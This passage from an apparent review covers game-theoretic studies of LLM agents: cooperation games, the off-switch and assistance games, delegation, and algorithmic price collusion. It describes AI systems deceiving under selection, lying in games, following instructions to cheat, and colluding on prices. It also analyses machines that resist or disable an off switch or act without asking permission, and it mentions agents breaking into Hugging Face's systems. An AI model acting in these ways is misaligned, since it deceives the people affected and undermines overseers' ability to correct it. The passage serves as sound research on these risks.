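When the researchers asked which strategy earned more, three of the models mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their payments stayed the same. This is partly due to the prompt, in which players were told that the group "must" reach the target but were never given a goal. Neutral wording made little difference by itself. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own final cash mattered, the average payment at zero risk fell to 0.3 for Claude and 1.4 for Gemini, but both still paid about 20 at p = 0.1. With this addition, only GPT-5.6 Luna behaved roughly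 as the theory predicts, paying 7.7 at p = 0.1 and 20.1 at p = 0.9.

The models responded to their partners. When they played with five programs that always paid a fixed amount, the choice of program explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in four models' payments, while risk explained at most 5 per cent. But the responses were often poor. When playing with programs that never paid, Qwen and Grok each paid more than 11 units on average after the target had become unreachable.

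Groups whose contributions added up to exactly the target were also fragile. Six copies of Gemini never missed the target, but when a copy of Qwen replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude usually contributed slightly more than they needed to, so they could make up for a member who contributed too little.

All members of a group face the same risk, so whoever contributes least earns most. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their games to calculate which models would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of exactly six at p = 0.9, selection produced groups that reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if a model was picked at random. At moderate and high risk, the advantage passed from Qwen to Gemini once the population reached seven or eight agents, partly because agents in a larger population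 also compare themselves with members of other groups, where a different mix of models may have earned more.

### Copying the strategies of survivors

Cultural evolution is change in a population through copying ideas or habits rather than genes. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tests whether this process makes language models more cooperative. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, half of them are donors who decide how much to give a partner, and the partner receives double that amount. No two agents meet twice, so only strangers who know what a donor gave before can reward it. Donors see what their partner gave in the previous round, what the recipient of that gift had given earlier, and so on for up to three rounds. Agents end with 30,720 units on average if every donor gives everything, and with 10 if nobody gives.

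Vallinder and Hughes ran populations of language model agents for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models. Between generations, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o.

Even among Claude agents, cooperation took hold in only three of the five runs. First-generation donors gave on average 50, 53 and 54 per cent of their wealth in those three runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation can't start if initial donations fall below some threshold, though five runs are too few to locate one. Such a threshold would resemble the minimum share of the population that tit for tat needs to spread among defectors.

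In some runs, donors could also spend some of their wealth to destroy twice as much of a partner's. Populations of Claude agents became richer with this option, although donors used it in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini donors used it in 14 per cent of encounters, and their populations became much poorer.

It is less clear that selection caused the growth in cooperation. Agents survived by being richer than others in their own population, which favours stingy agents unless donors treat them worse. In Claude's best run, selection favoured more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run. But Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. If a model tends to make the strategies it reads more generous or more cautious, that could produce the same trends even if agents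 survived at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility but didn't test it.

### What held for newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using a design that Willis and others introduced in 2025. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then turned them into programs. Twelve agents, four with each attitude, played matches of 1,000 rounds. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to leave copies, and the process continued until one attitude had taken over. Each condition had 500 runs. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude would take over in a third of the runs.

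The cooperative attitude took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style, and the neutral attitude in the other two. The aggressive attitude took over in an average of 13 per cent of runs. When every move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, the average rose to 29 per cent, so mistakes removed most of the selection against aggression.

The long matches probably explain much of the cooperation. Over 1,000 rounds, an aggressor gains almost nothing from exploiting its partner before the partner retaliates. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned only 45 per cent as much as its cooperative ones.

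The same bias towards cooperation had appeared earlier with ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As before, asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategies also narrowed the gap between aggressive and cooperative payoffs. However, the order of the model families changed. GPT-4o had been the least cooperative model in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, but GPT-5.4 Mini produced the highest rate of cooperative takeovers here, 70 per cent with one prompt style. The games differ too much for this to show that OpenAI's models became more cooperative, but the change does make a lasting ranking of companies hard to defend.

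*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a follow-up on models from four Chinese laboratories, used GPT-5.4 Mini to translate all the strategies into code, so that differences in programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. With the basic prompt, the aggressive attitude took over in 1 per cent of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 in between. The average was 5 per cent, the same as for the four Western models, so the differences between laboratories were larger than the difference between Chinese and Western models.

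Cooperation was the most common outcome in only six of the 12 Chinese combinations. That number rose to nine when another model did the translation, and several results were near-ties between cooperative and neutral strategies. Neutral strategies almost always cooperated with cooperative ones, so the low rate of aggressive takeovers is a better guide to how a population behaves than the count of winners.

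### Fisheries that collapse

GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and others introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), tests whether language models can share a resource that recovers only if they leave enough of it. Typically, five copies of a model share a fishery, a pasture or a river that factories pollute. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the resource starts each run at up to 100 units, and whatever the agents leave doubles before the next round, up to a limit of 100. The resource collapses if it falls below 5 units, and a run lasts at most 12 rounds.

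If each of the five agents takes 10 units per round, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and each agent collects 120 over the full run. If each tries to take 12, the stock falls to 80 and then 40, and the agents empty it in the third round. Each then has only 32 units, almost three quarters less than if they had taken 10 per round.

Only the largest and most powerful models that Piatti and others tested sustained the resource, and the best had a survival rate below 54 per cent. Communication between agents was important to success. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures to agents that couldn't reason about the long-term effects of their harvests. If so, the agents failed partly because they lacked skill, since even a selfish agent loses when the fishery collapses in the third round.

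Agents may see a problem and still fail to agree on a remedy. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents managing a fishery wrote rules as short programs and voted on them. A rule could fine agents, move resources between them or expel a member. In the harshest setting, the harvest couldn't support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by expelling members, but almost never passed them. Whether this is a failure depends on what people want from such agents, since a group that readily expelled its members would also be worrying. A group may also fail because its task is impossible, so *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) calculates whether a central planner could have sustained the resource.

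### Hundreds of agents

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each choose a model and tell it to be either selfish or concerned for the group. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies in advance as programs, which then played games of 20 rounds. After each set of games, users compared payoffs with a random peer and sometimes copied that peer's model and instruction. The table shows averages from the end of 100 runs, each lasting 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0 for the lowest possible total payoff and 100 for the highest.

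| Game | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 4: group-minded users | Groups of 64: welfare | Groups of 64: group-minded users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65 | 40% | 4 | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57 | 18% | 23 | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91 | 56% | 15 | 19% |

In this version of the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit in each round if at least half the group contributes.

Small groups help cooperation because some consist entirely of cooperators. If half the users are group-minded, one in 16 groups of four contains only group-minded users, while a group of 64 almost never does. The members of all-cooperative groups earn a lot, and others copy them.

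Group size also changed the incentives. The public pot always doubled, so a contributor got back half of each unit in a group of four but only 1/32 of it in a group of 64. Part of the collapse in the public goods game therefore comes from a stronger incentive to defect, rather than from group size itself. Agents also saw only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't single out a defector. In long two-player matches, where Zúñiga Bolívar found cooperation, a player can retaliate directly against a defector.

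When every agent in a group of 64 used one of Gemini's group-minded strategies, the group achieved only half of the possible welfare from the shared resource. However, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four.

### Conventions and collective bias

Groups can also fail when no agent gains by defecting. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied 24 agents that met in random pairs and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five meetings and wasn't told that it belonged to a population.

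Every population settled on a single letter. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took no more than about 15 rounds, while Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 also reached agreement. Agreement is self-reinforcing because an agent that has just matched its partner almost always repeats its letter, which makes that letter more likely to match again.

The populations chose some letters more often than others, even where individual agents had no preference in their first choice. Ashery and colleagues traced this by offering only two letters, M and Q, to an agent that remembered two failed matches, with its own and its partner's letters reversed in the second. With one such memory, the agent chose M 84.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped M and Q throughout the memory, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time, whereas an unbiased agent would have chosen Q as often as it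 had chosen M. The bias appeared only after agents had some history, so a test of their first choices would have missed it. Repeated meetings turned it into a preference of the whole population.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The whole population switched if there were enough of them, and otherwise the two letters coexisted. Theoretical models put the critical share between 10 and 40 per cent, and experiments with people suggest about 25 per cent, or six agents in 24. For language models, the threshold varied with the letter and the model. Overturning the letter that the population tended to favour took a larger minority than overturning the other letter, and the size of this difference depended on the model. Someone trying to change a harmful convention, or protect a useful one, would therefore need to measure the threshold for that convention.

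### Deception and other harmful traits under selection

Selection can also spread behaviour that nobody rewards directly. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their instructions, an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. When an agent went bankrupt, they replaced it with one that had a reworded copy of a top earner's instructions. They ran each market ten times.

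Agents in both markets earned 100 units for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but each token (a fragment of text) an agent wrote cost 1 unit. Agents in this market started with 1,000 units and at first wrote about 309 tokens per answer, so a typical agent would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. By the end, agents wrote about 160 tokens per answer, and accuracy had fallen to 10 per cent. No agent knew the payment rules or received feedback, so none could have planned to cheat its customers.

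Pilgrim and colleagues also ran the control that the donor game experiment lacked, in which agents were removed at random. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. Rewording alone may therefore account for some of the improvement in the first market, but it can't explain the fall in the second.

Wrong answers aren't necessarily deceptive. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a closer case from Ying and others (2026), in which agents bidding for contracts came to misrepresent their abilities and won more work as a result. Competition rewarded the deception, but each agent revised its own instructions after reflecting on its results. Selection therefore took place among each agent's ideas rather than among the members of a population, since copies of dishonest agents did not replace honest ones.

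Deception can also appear without selection. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, let agents in a game about conflict and shared resources announce their next attack. Some announcements were false even when the agents had no permission to lie. Explicit permission mainly increased bluffing and misdirection. If agents that lied more did better as a result, selection could make lying more common, but the experiment didn't test this.

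### Adaptation, fixed habits and real copying

An agent adapts if it changes its behaviour when the payoffs or its partners change. By this standard, the models in the collective-risk game adapted to their partners but barely to the risk. Without Huynh and colleagues' test at zero risk, the models' cooperation at high risk would have looked like a sensible response to the risk. The arithmetic market shows that a population can adapt even if its members don't, so growth in cooperation over generations is poor evidence that any agent has learned to cooperate.

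The copying experiments changed prompts, strategies or the shares of existing models, as CoopEval's selection test also did, but none changed a model's weights. Retraining on successful runs could alter a model's behaviour in situations unlike those runs, and these experiments can't show which behaviours would change together. They also choose survivors by a single score. Willis and colleagues note that the users in their study had no brand loyalty or switching costs, and they treat their results as a guide to risks, not a forecast of how quickly any real population would change.

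A test of retraining would need a control like the one in the arithmetic market. One copy of a model could train on its most profitable runs and another on runs chosen at random. Without the second copy, researchers couldn't distinguish the effect of selecting for profit from the effect of any further training on the model's own output.

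## Models and experiments that include people and their values

In the experiments on groups of language models, the researchers knew every payoff because they had written the rules. A machine that works for a person usually doesn't know that person's payoffs, because people find it hard to say exactly what they want. The person has private information, as in the bargaining models, but has no reason to hide it if the machine is there to help.

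### A payoff that only the person knows

In an assistance game, a person and a machine receive the same payoff, which depends on a parameter θ that stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the machine starts with only a probability for each possible value. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the game as a formal definition of the problem of aligning a machine's values with a person's. Because the two share a payoff, the machine gains by learning what the person wants and the person gains by teaching it, so nobody has to program the machine to learn or ask questions.

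The proposal improves on a simpler idea, in which a machine watches a person, infers which payoff their behaviour maximises, and adopts that payoff as its own. A machine that watched someone make coffee every morning would then try to get coffee for itself. The simpler idea also assumes that people act as they would if nobody were watching. They would then do the task efficiently, which is often a poor way to teach it.

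For example, suppose a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the machine watches, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person maximizing the value of the first two items makes two staples. The machine then infers only that θ is below ½ and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50. This lowers the value of the person's items by 0.02 but raises the value of the machine's by 4.1. In the best equilibrium, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

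This equilibrium requires both players to know in advance how the machine will interpret each action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program people to follow such a plan. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how much the interpretation matters. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. The robot assigns probability ¾ to the person wanting an L shape and ¼ to the person wanting a different shape. The next block can go at the side or on top for the L, but must go at the side for the other shape.

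The person wants the other shape and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person is simply building expects this move half the time if the goal is the L, and always if it is the other shape. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the other shape rises only from 0.25 to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.375) = 0.4, so the robot completes the L. No move by the person could have prevented this. A robot that assumes the person is trying to communicate reasons that someone who wanted the L would have put the block on top, because that would have ruled out the other shape. It therefore identifies the goal in one step.

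Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this second way of interpreting moves gives people more control even if they aren't deliberately teaching. That seems right for people who learn how the robot responds. But someone who wanted the L and put a block at the side without thinking could now get the wrong shape.

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games with only about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant predicts the person's goal and next actions, then searches through possible plans. In tests with a simulated person, it reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179, and the pair finished slightly more of the house.

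Human participants rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert's help and 4.0 for the expert. The assistant also learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the other extra blocks. However, the researchers could score every block as right or wrong because a house has an exact blueprint, and few of the things people want from a machine have one.

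Laidlaw and colleagues tried a small change to the shared payoff, rewarding an earlier assistant only for its own correct blocks. This made learning easier, but they warn that it could be dangerous because such an assistant might gain by preventing the person from building.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask whether a machine that is unsure of its goal would behave differently. A machine considering an action can act immediately, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person either allows the action or switches the machine off.

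Suppose the action is worth +10 or −8 to the person with equal probability, and only the person knows which. Acting immediately is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1 on average. If the machine waits, a person who never errs allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth ½ × 10 = 5 on average. The machine therefore does better to wait, even though the action is worthwhile on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person never lowers the payoff, and that it raises the payoff whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

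Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth

½ × 10(1 − e) − ½ × 8e = 5 − 9e,

which is more than 1 if e is below 4/9. The machine accepts guidance from a person who is wrong up to 44 per cent of the time because it knows so little itself. If it were 90 per cent sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 8.2 and waiting 9 − 9.8e, so it would wait only for a person who erred less than about 8 per cent of the time. A machine that is certain gains nothing by waiting and loses if the person might err. This can be desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

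Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. The model assumes the machine can learn about the payoff only from the person's decision. If the machine had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

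*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the machine might have and any pattern of human error. *The AI Off-Switch Problem as a Signalling Game* finds that when people have limited rationality, a machine's uncertainty about what they want is necessary but not sufficient for it to leave its switch alone. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) objects that a machine might not value learning, and that even one that does might not expect to learn people's actual preferences.

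### When the person knows less or the machine is wrong

The person in the off-switch game knows what the action is worth. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) consider a person who knows only some of the facts that determine its worth. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files that suits either the old or the new version of the operating system. The person knows only which version the system is, and the assistant knows only which version the code suits. The four possible combinations, shown in the table, are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0.

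| System version | Payoff from running old code | Payoff from running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The person does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person whose payoff it shares. Someone who saw only that it had acted without permission couldn't tell it from a misaligned machine.

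If the person knows everything the machine knows, the machine can always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues find cases in which giving the person more information makes the machine defer less. Limited communication can also make the machine defer less. If the machine can communicate everything it has observed, the person can safely make every decision, but the person may not have time to take it all in.

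In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) raises the more basic objection that the machine's model of the payoff may contain a mistake. In his example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ and an alternative is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal chance. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty machine values the action at 2 or 54, so it takes the action whatever the person recommends, and the person loses 50 when θ is 1. This combination of a faulty machine and θ = 1 occurs in 5 per cent of cases and lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other cases cannot make up for that loss, because no payoff in the game exceeds 2.

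An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because a faulty machine calculates that it would lose by stopping. If its designers hard-code it to stop on command, the person can get an average of 0.9. But a faulty machine avoids the situations in which the switch works if it can. Rewarding the machine for stopping also fails, because a large reward leads even a machine without the fault to switch itself off.

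Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident machine would be hard to correct, and leave errors in the model to future work. Carey considers it impractical to make the machine uncertain about its own code as well, because the machine would have to reason about every error that might matter. He prefers a shutdown mechanism that works as long as one small, carefully checked component is correct. The two approaches are compatible. The assistance game gives a machine with a sound model a reason to accept correction, and a hard-coded switch can stop some machines whose models are faulty.

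People make mistakes, so to learn what someone wants, a machine must know how their goals lead to their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't reveal both. If someone always takes the stairs, they may like stairs and choose well, or prefer lifts and choose badly every time. Both explanations would still fit after any amount of further observation.

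When several explanations fit a person's behavior, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here because the reversed explanation, that the person wants the opposite of what they pursue and consistently chooses badly, is about as simple as the sensible one. Other explanations are even simpler, such as the theory that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. In the off-switch game, a person pressing the switch is evidence against the machine's planned action only if the machine assumes that people usually press it for good reasons. Observing behavior cannot establish that assumption, so someone has to build it in.

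Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that people can interpret one another because they share assumptions, which a designer could use. Laidlaw and colleagues instead avoided the problem by recording five people building houses from a blueprint displayed on the screen. Because they knew the goal as well as the behaviour, they could learn how one led to the other. This method works for goals that an experimenter can assign, which don't include a person's values.

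### Many people with conflicting values

A machine that serves several people needs a rule for combining what they want, even if it knows each person's preferences perfectly. Social choice theory studies such rules. Suppose three people rank three plans:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Bob | B | C | A |
| Cem | C | A | B |

Ann and Cem prefer A to B, Ann and Bob prefer B to C, and Bob and Cem prefer C to A. Whatever plan the machine follows, two of the three want to replace it with another. If it obeyed every majority, it would keep switching from A to C to B and back to A.

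In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. No rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions: if everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group; the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two; and no single person always decides. A rule can still work when the possible rankings are limited. For example, if the plans differ only in cost and each person prefers plans closer to their ideal cost, majority voting among an odd number of people produces no cycle.

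Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. A machine could add up payoffs instead, as the population models do when they measure social welfare:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Cem | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 16 | 14 |

The rankings are the same as before, but B now has the highest total. Comparing totals requires someone to decide that a point for Ann counts as much as a point for Bob, which no observation of their choices can settle. It also gives people a reason to mislead the machine. If Ann claims that B is worth nothing to her, B's total falls to 10, the machine chooses A, and she gets 10 instead of 6.

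Voting doesn't remove this incentive. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if a voting rule involves no chance and can select any of three or more options, then either one person dictates the result or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. Suppose the three people first vote between A and B, and then between the winner and C. If all vote honestly, A beats B but then loses to C, Ann's last choice. If Ann instead votes for B in the first round, B wins both rounds.

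In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) apply these results to a machine that learns from several people and then maximises the sum of their payoffs. In their model, people show what they want by choosing among options that also affect their own payoffs, so a person who pretends to dislike something has to go without it for a while. Fickinger and colleagues explore how much this sacrifice discourages people from misleading the machine. It should deter people most when they spend a long time demonstrating their preferences compared with the time the machine then spends acting on them.

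### Prosocial instructions and moral rewards

Some researchers choose a value in advance and try to give it to the agent, instead of having the agent learn what particular people want. The easiest way is to write the value into the prompt. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, instructed GPT-3.5 to be cooperative, competitive, altruistic or selfish. The model then played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other must accept the split.

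The instructions changed this old model's behaviour roughly as intended in the dictator game, but less reliably in the repeated game. An altruistic dictator only has to give more, but a cooperative player must also decide how to treat a partner that defects. In Han and colleagues' experiments with rescaled penalties, some newer models also misapplied such instructions, cooperating more when the prompt described them as selfish.

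In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant and others (2025) trained a small language model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards based on two moral theories. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological, or duty-based, reward penalised the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. The model learned both kinds of behaviour, and moral training could also undo a selfish strategy learned earlier. Some of the moral strategies carried over to other games with a similar table of payoffs.

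With the standard payoffs (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 1), the two players' total is 3 + 3 = 6 if both cooperate, 4 + 1 = 5 if one does and 2 + 2 = 4 if neither does. The utilitarian reward therefore favours cooperation whatever the partner does. A model that had learned to value the total would behave identically in this game to one that had learned always to cooperate. They could differ in Chicken, where the total is 6 whether one driver swerves or both do. An agent that valued only the total would have no reason to swerve if its partner was already swerving. Success in a similar game therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to value the total rather than always to cooperate.

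Neither result shows how the model would treat people in an open-ended task. The utilitarian reward also counts only the players' payoffs, not customers', so it would encourage two petrol stations' pricing programs to keep prices high.

### When people delegate to machines

People's behaviour may also change when a machine acts for them. Fernández Domingos and others (2022) studied this with the collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must raise enough money to avoid a likely loss. Some participants chose their own contributions each round. Others chose or configured an artificial agent beforehand to play every round for them. Groups that delegated contributed more, and they succeeded more often, as Huynh and colleagues also note. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people with agents. Participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people would.

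In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis and others, 2025), participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could gain by lying. Most were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and controlled it by writing explicit rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Cheating increased most when they only set a goal, because they could get the machine to lie without telling it to.

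Two differences in design probably explain much of the contrast. In the collective-risk dilemma, an agent that contributes also helps protect its owner's money, and choosing it in advance commits the owner, who can't stop contributing in anger when someone else pays too little. In the die-roll task, honesty brought the participant no money, and no other player could respond to a lie. The participants in the dilemma also chose how their agents would contribute, whereas those who set a profit goal in the die-roll task could leave the dishonest step to the machine. These experiments suggest that people behave better when an agent's instructions spell out what it will do, but they don't support a general claim that delegation makes people better or worse.

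Köbis and others also had participants write instructions for language models and for human agents. The models were much more likely than the people to follow instructions to cheat fully. Explicitly forbidding cheating in the task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. A model that cheats on request is aligned in the narrow sense that it serves its principal, but it harms whoever bears the loss from the lie.

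### Alignment as matching models and preferences

Active inference offers another way to describe how a person and a machine should interact. It treats both as acting on generative models, which include the observations they prefer. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) proposes modelling the preferences of both and aligning them, so that the computer acts in the person's interest. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) argues that aligned behaviour depends on choosing the right generative model, because an agent's behaviour follows entirely from that model.

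The approach has a precedent in theories of human communication. *A World unto Itself* (2019) describes how people infer the mental states behind one another's actions, helped by a prior expectation that their minds are alike. That expectation is reasonable between people with similar bodies and upbringings, but a machine's designers would have to justify it separately.

Preferences are also a difficult part of the theory. Alignment researcher Jan Kulveit tells Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that an active-inference system without added preferences would mainly try to make its surroundings predictable. He suggests that evolution gives animals "fixed priors", such as an expectation of normal body temperature that never adjusts to the cold. Somebody has to choose a machine's priors, and *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* predicts that finding out people's preferences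 will take considerable research. Kulveit adds that the mathematics is still unfinished.

Matching a person's preferences literally would bring back the coffee problem, since the machine would want coffee for itself rather than for the person. The empathy model avoids this by having an agent score its partner's outcomes, but the agent still judges those outcomes through its own observations. Filan asks why a system that predicts it will see a cup shouldn't be satisfied with a picture of one. Similarly, a machine that expects to see a contented user might learn to control what it sees, or what the user shows.

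Making the machine's model of the world match the person's may not be desirable either. If a person and a machine both prefer dry clothes, but only the machine knows that rain is coming, a machine with the person's beliefs would leave the umbrella at home. In the file-deletion example, each player is useful because it knows something the other doesn't. *Free-Energy Equilibria* allows for such differences by studying agents whose models may be biased or wrong.

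In *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, Takahashi (2026) defines alignment as "processability, not agreement". He argues that people with different models of the world notice different errors, so AI should help them understand one another without making them think alike. This seems a better goal than agreement for an AI that mediates between people, but it doesn't settle what the AI should do when people understand each other perfectly and still want different plans.

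## Observations of deployed agents and markets

Nobody designed the games that deployed agents play, so an observer has to infer the payoffs from what the agents do. Two cases have left enough records to compare with the mathematical models. One is software that sets prices, and the other is a group of OpenAI's agents that in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents, but it had tried to keep them apart and hadn't asked them to cooperate.

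### Pricing programs that learned to punish

Economists began to ask around 2015 whether independent pricing programs could learn to keep prices high. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), Calvano and colleagues turned this question into a heated debate. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), they simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation. The sellers saw one another's last prices but couldn't communicate.

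The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level, defined here as the Nash equilibrium of a single round. On a scale where the profit at that equilibrium is 0 and a perfect cartel's profit is 100, they usually earned between 70 and 90. With the standard payoffs, that would be 2.7 to 2.9 per round.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn that undercutting was profitable. They forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its own price in reply, and both then climbed back to their earlier prices over several rounds. This short punishment followed by forgiveness usually made the price cut unprofitable. Prices also fell when the programs gave little weight to future profits, as the grim-trigger condition predicts.

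Naive learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma rarely reach this outcome, so the result depends on the learning rule and the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that how stable such prices are depends on the timing of moves and on what the sellers can observe. The programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. A petrol station that changed its price ten times a day would take about 137 years to play 500,000 rounds. To keep prices high, commercial software must therefore learn faster, learn from past data, or use some other method.

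### What happened at German petrol stations

Assad and colleagues had detailed price records for German petrol stations, but no list of stations that had bought pricing software. They inferred adoption from sudden, lasting shifts in how often and by how much a station changed its price, and in how quickly it reacted to a rival. Many stations shifted in these ways around mid-2017, when the software became widely available.

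| Local market | Change in margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| Station without a competitor | No increase |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 28% |

The pattern in the table suggests that the programs affected competition, because software that merely predicted demand better should also have helped stations without competitors. Margins began to rise only about a year after adoption, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn.

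Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't. For example, an owner who already expects higher margins may be more willing to invest. To address this, Assad and colleagues used decisions made at each brand's headquarters. If a brand adopts the software widely, each of its stations is more likely to have it, regardless of local conditions. The method fails if the brand changed something else at the same time, such as its general pricing policy. Some of the inferred adoption dates may also be wrong, since a station with a more attentive manager could look like one with new software.

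Even if the software caused the increase, the programs need not have learned to punish. A fixed rule that matches any price cut within five minutes would be enough, because it leaves an undercutter only five minutes to profit. In the repeated game, this is like shortening each round, which brings δ close to 1 and makes cooperation easy to sustain. Two stations might also have bought programs that the same supplier had designed to behave alike. The year's delay is evidence against a fixed rule, but owners could have adjusted their settings gradually. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to inspect the programs or force one of them to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did.

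### Language models as sellers

Language models can reach high prices much faster than Q-learning programs. In a study by Fish and others, summarised in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), models in simulated markets did so within a few hundred rounds without any instruction to collude. Small changes in the wording of the prompt had a large effect on prices, and concern about starting a price war seems to be partly why the models kept them high.

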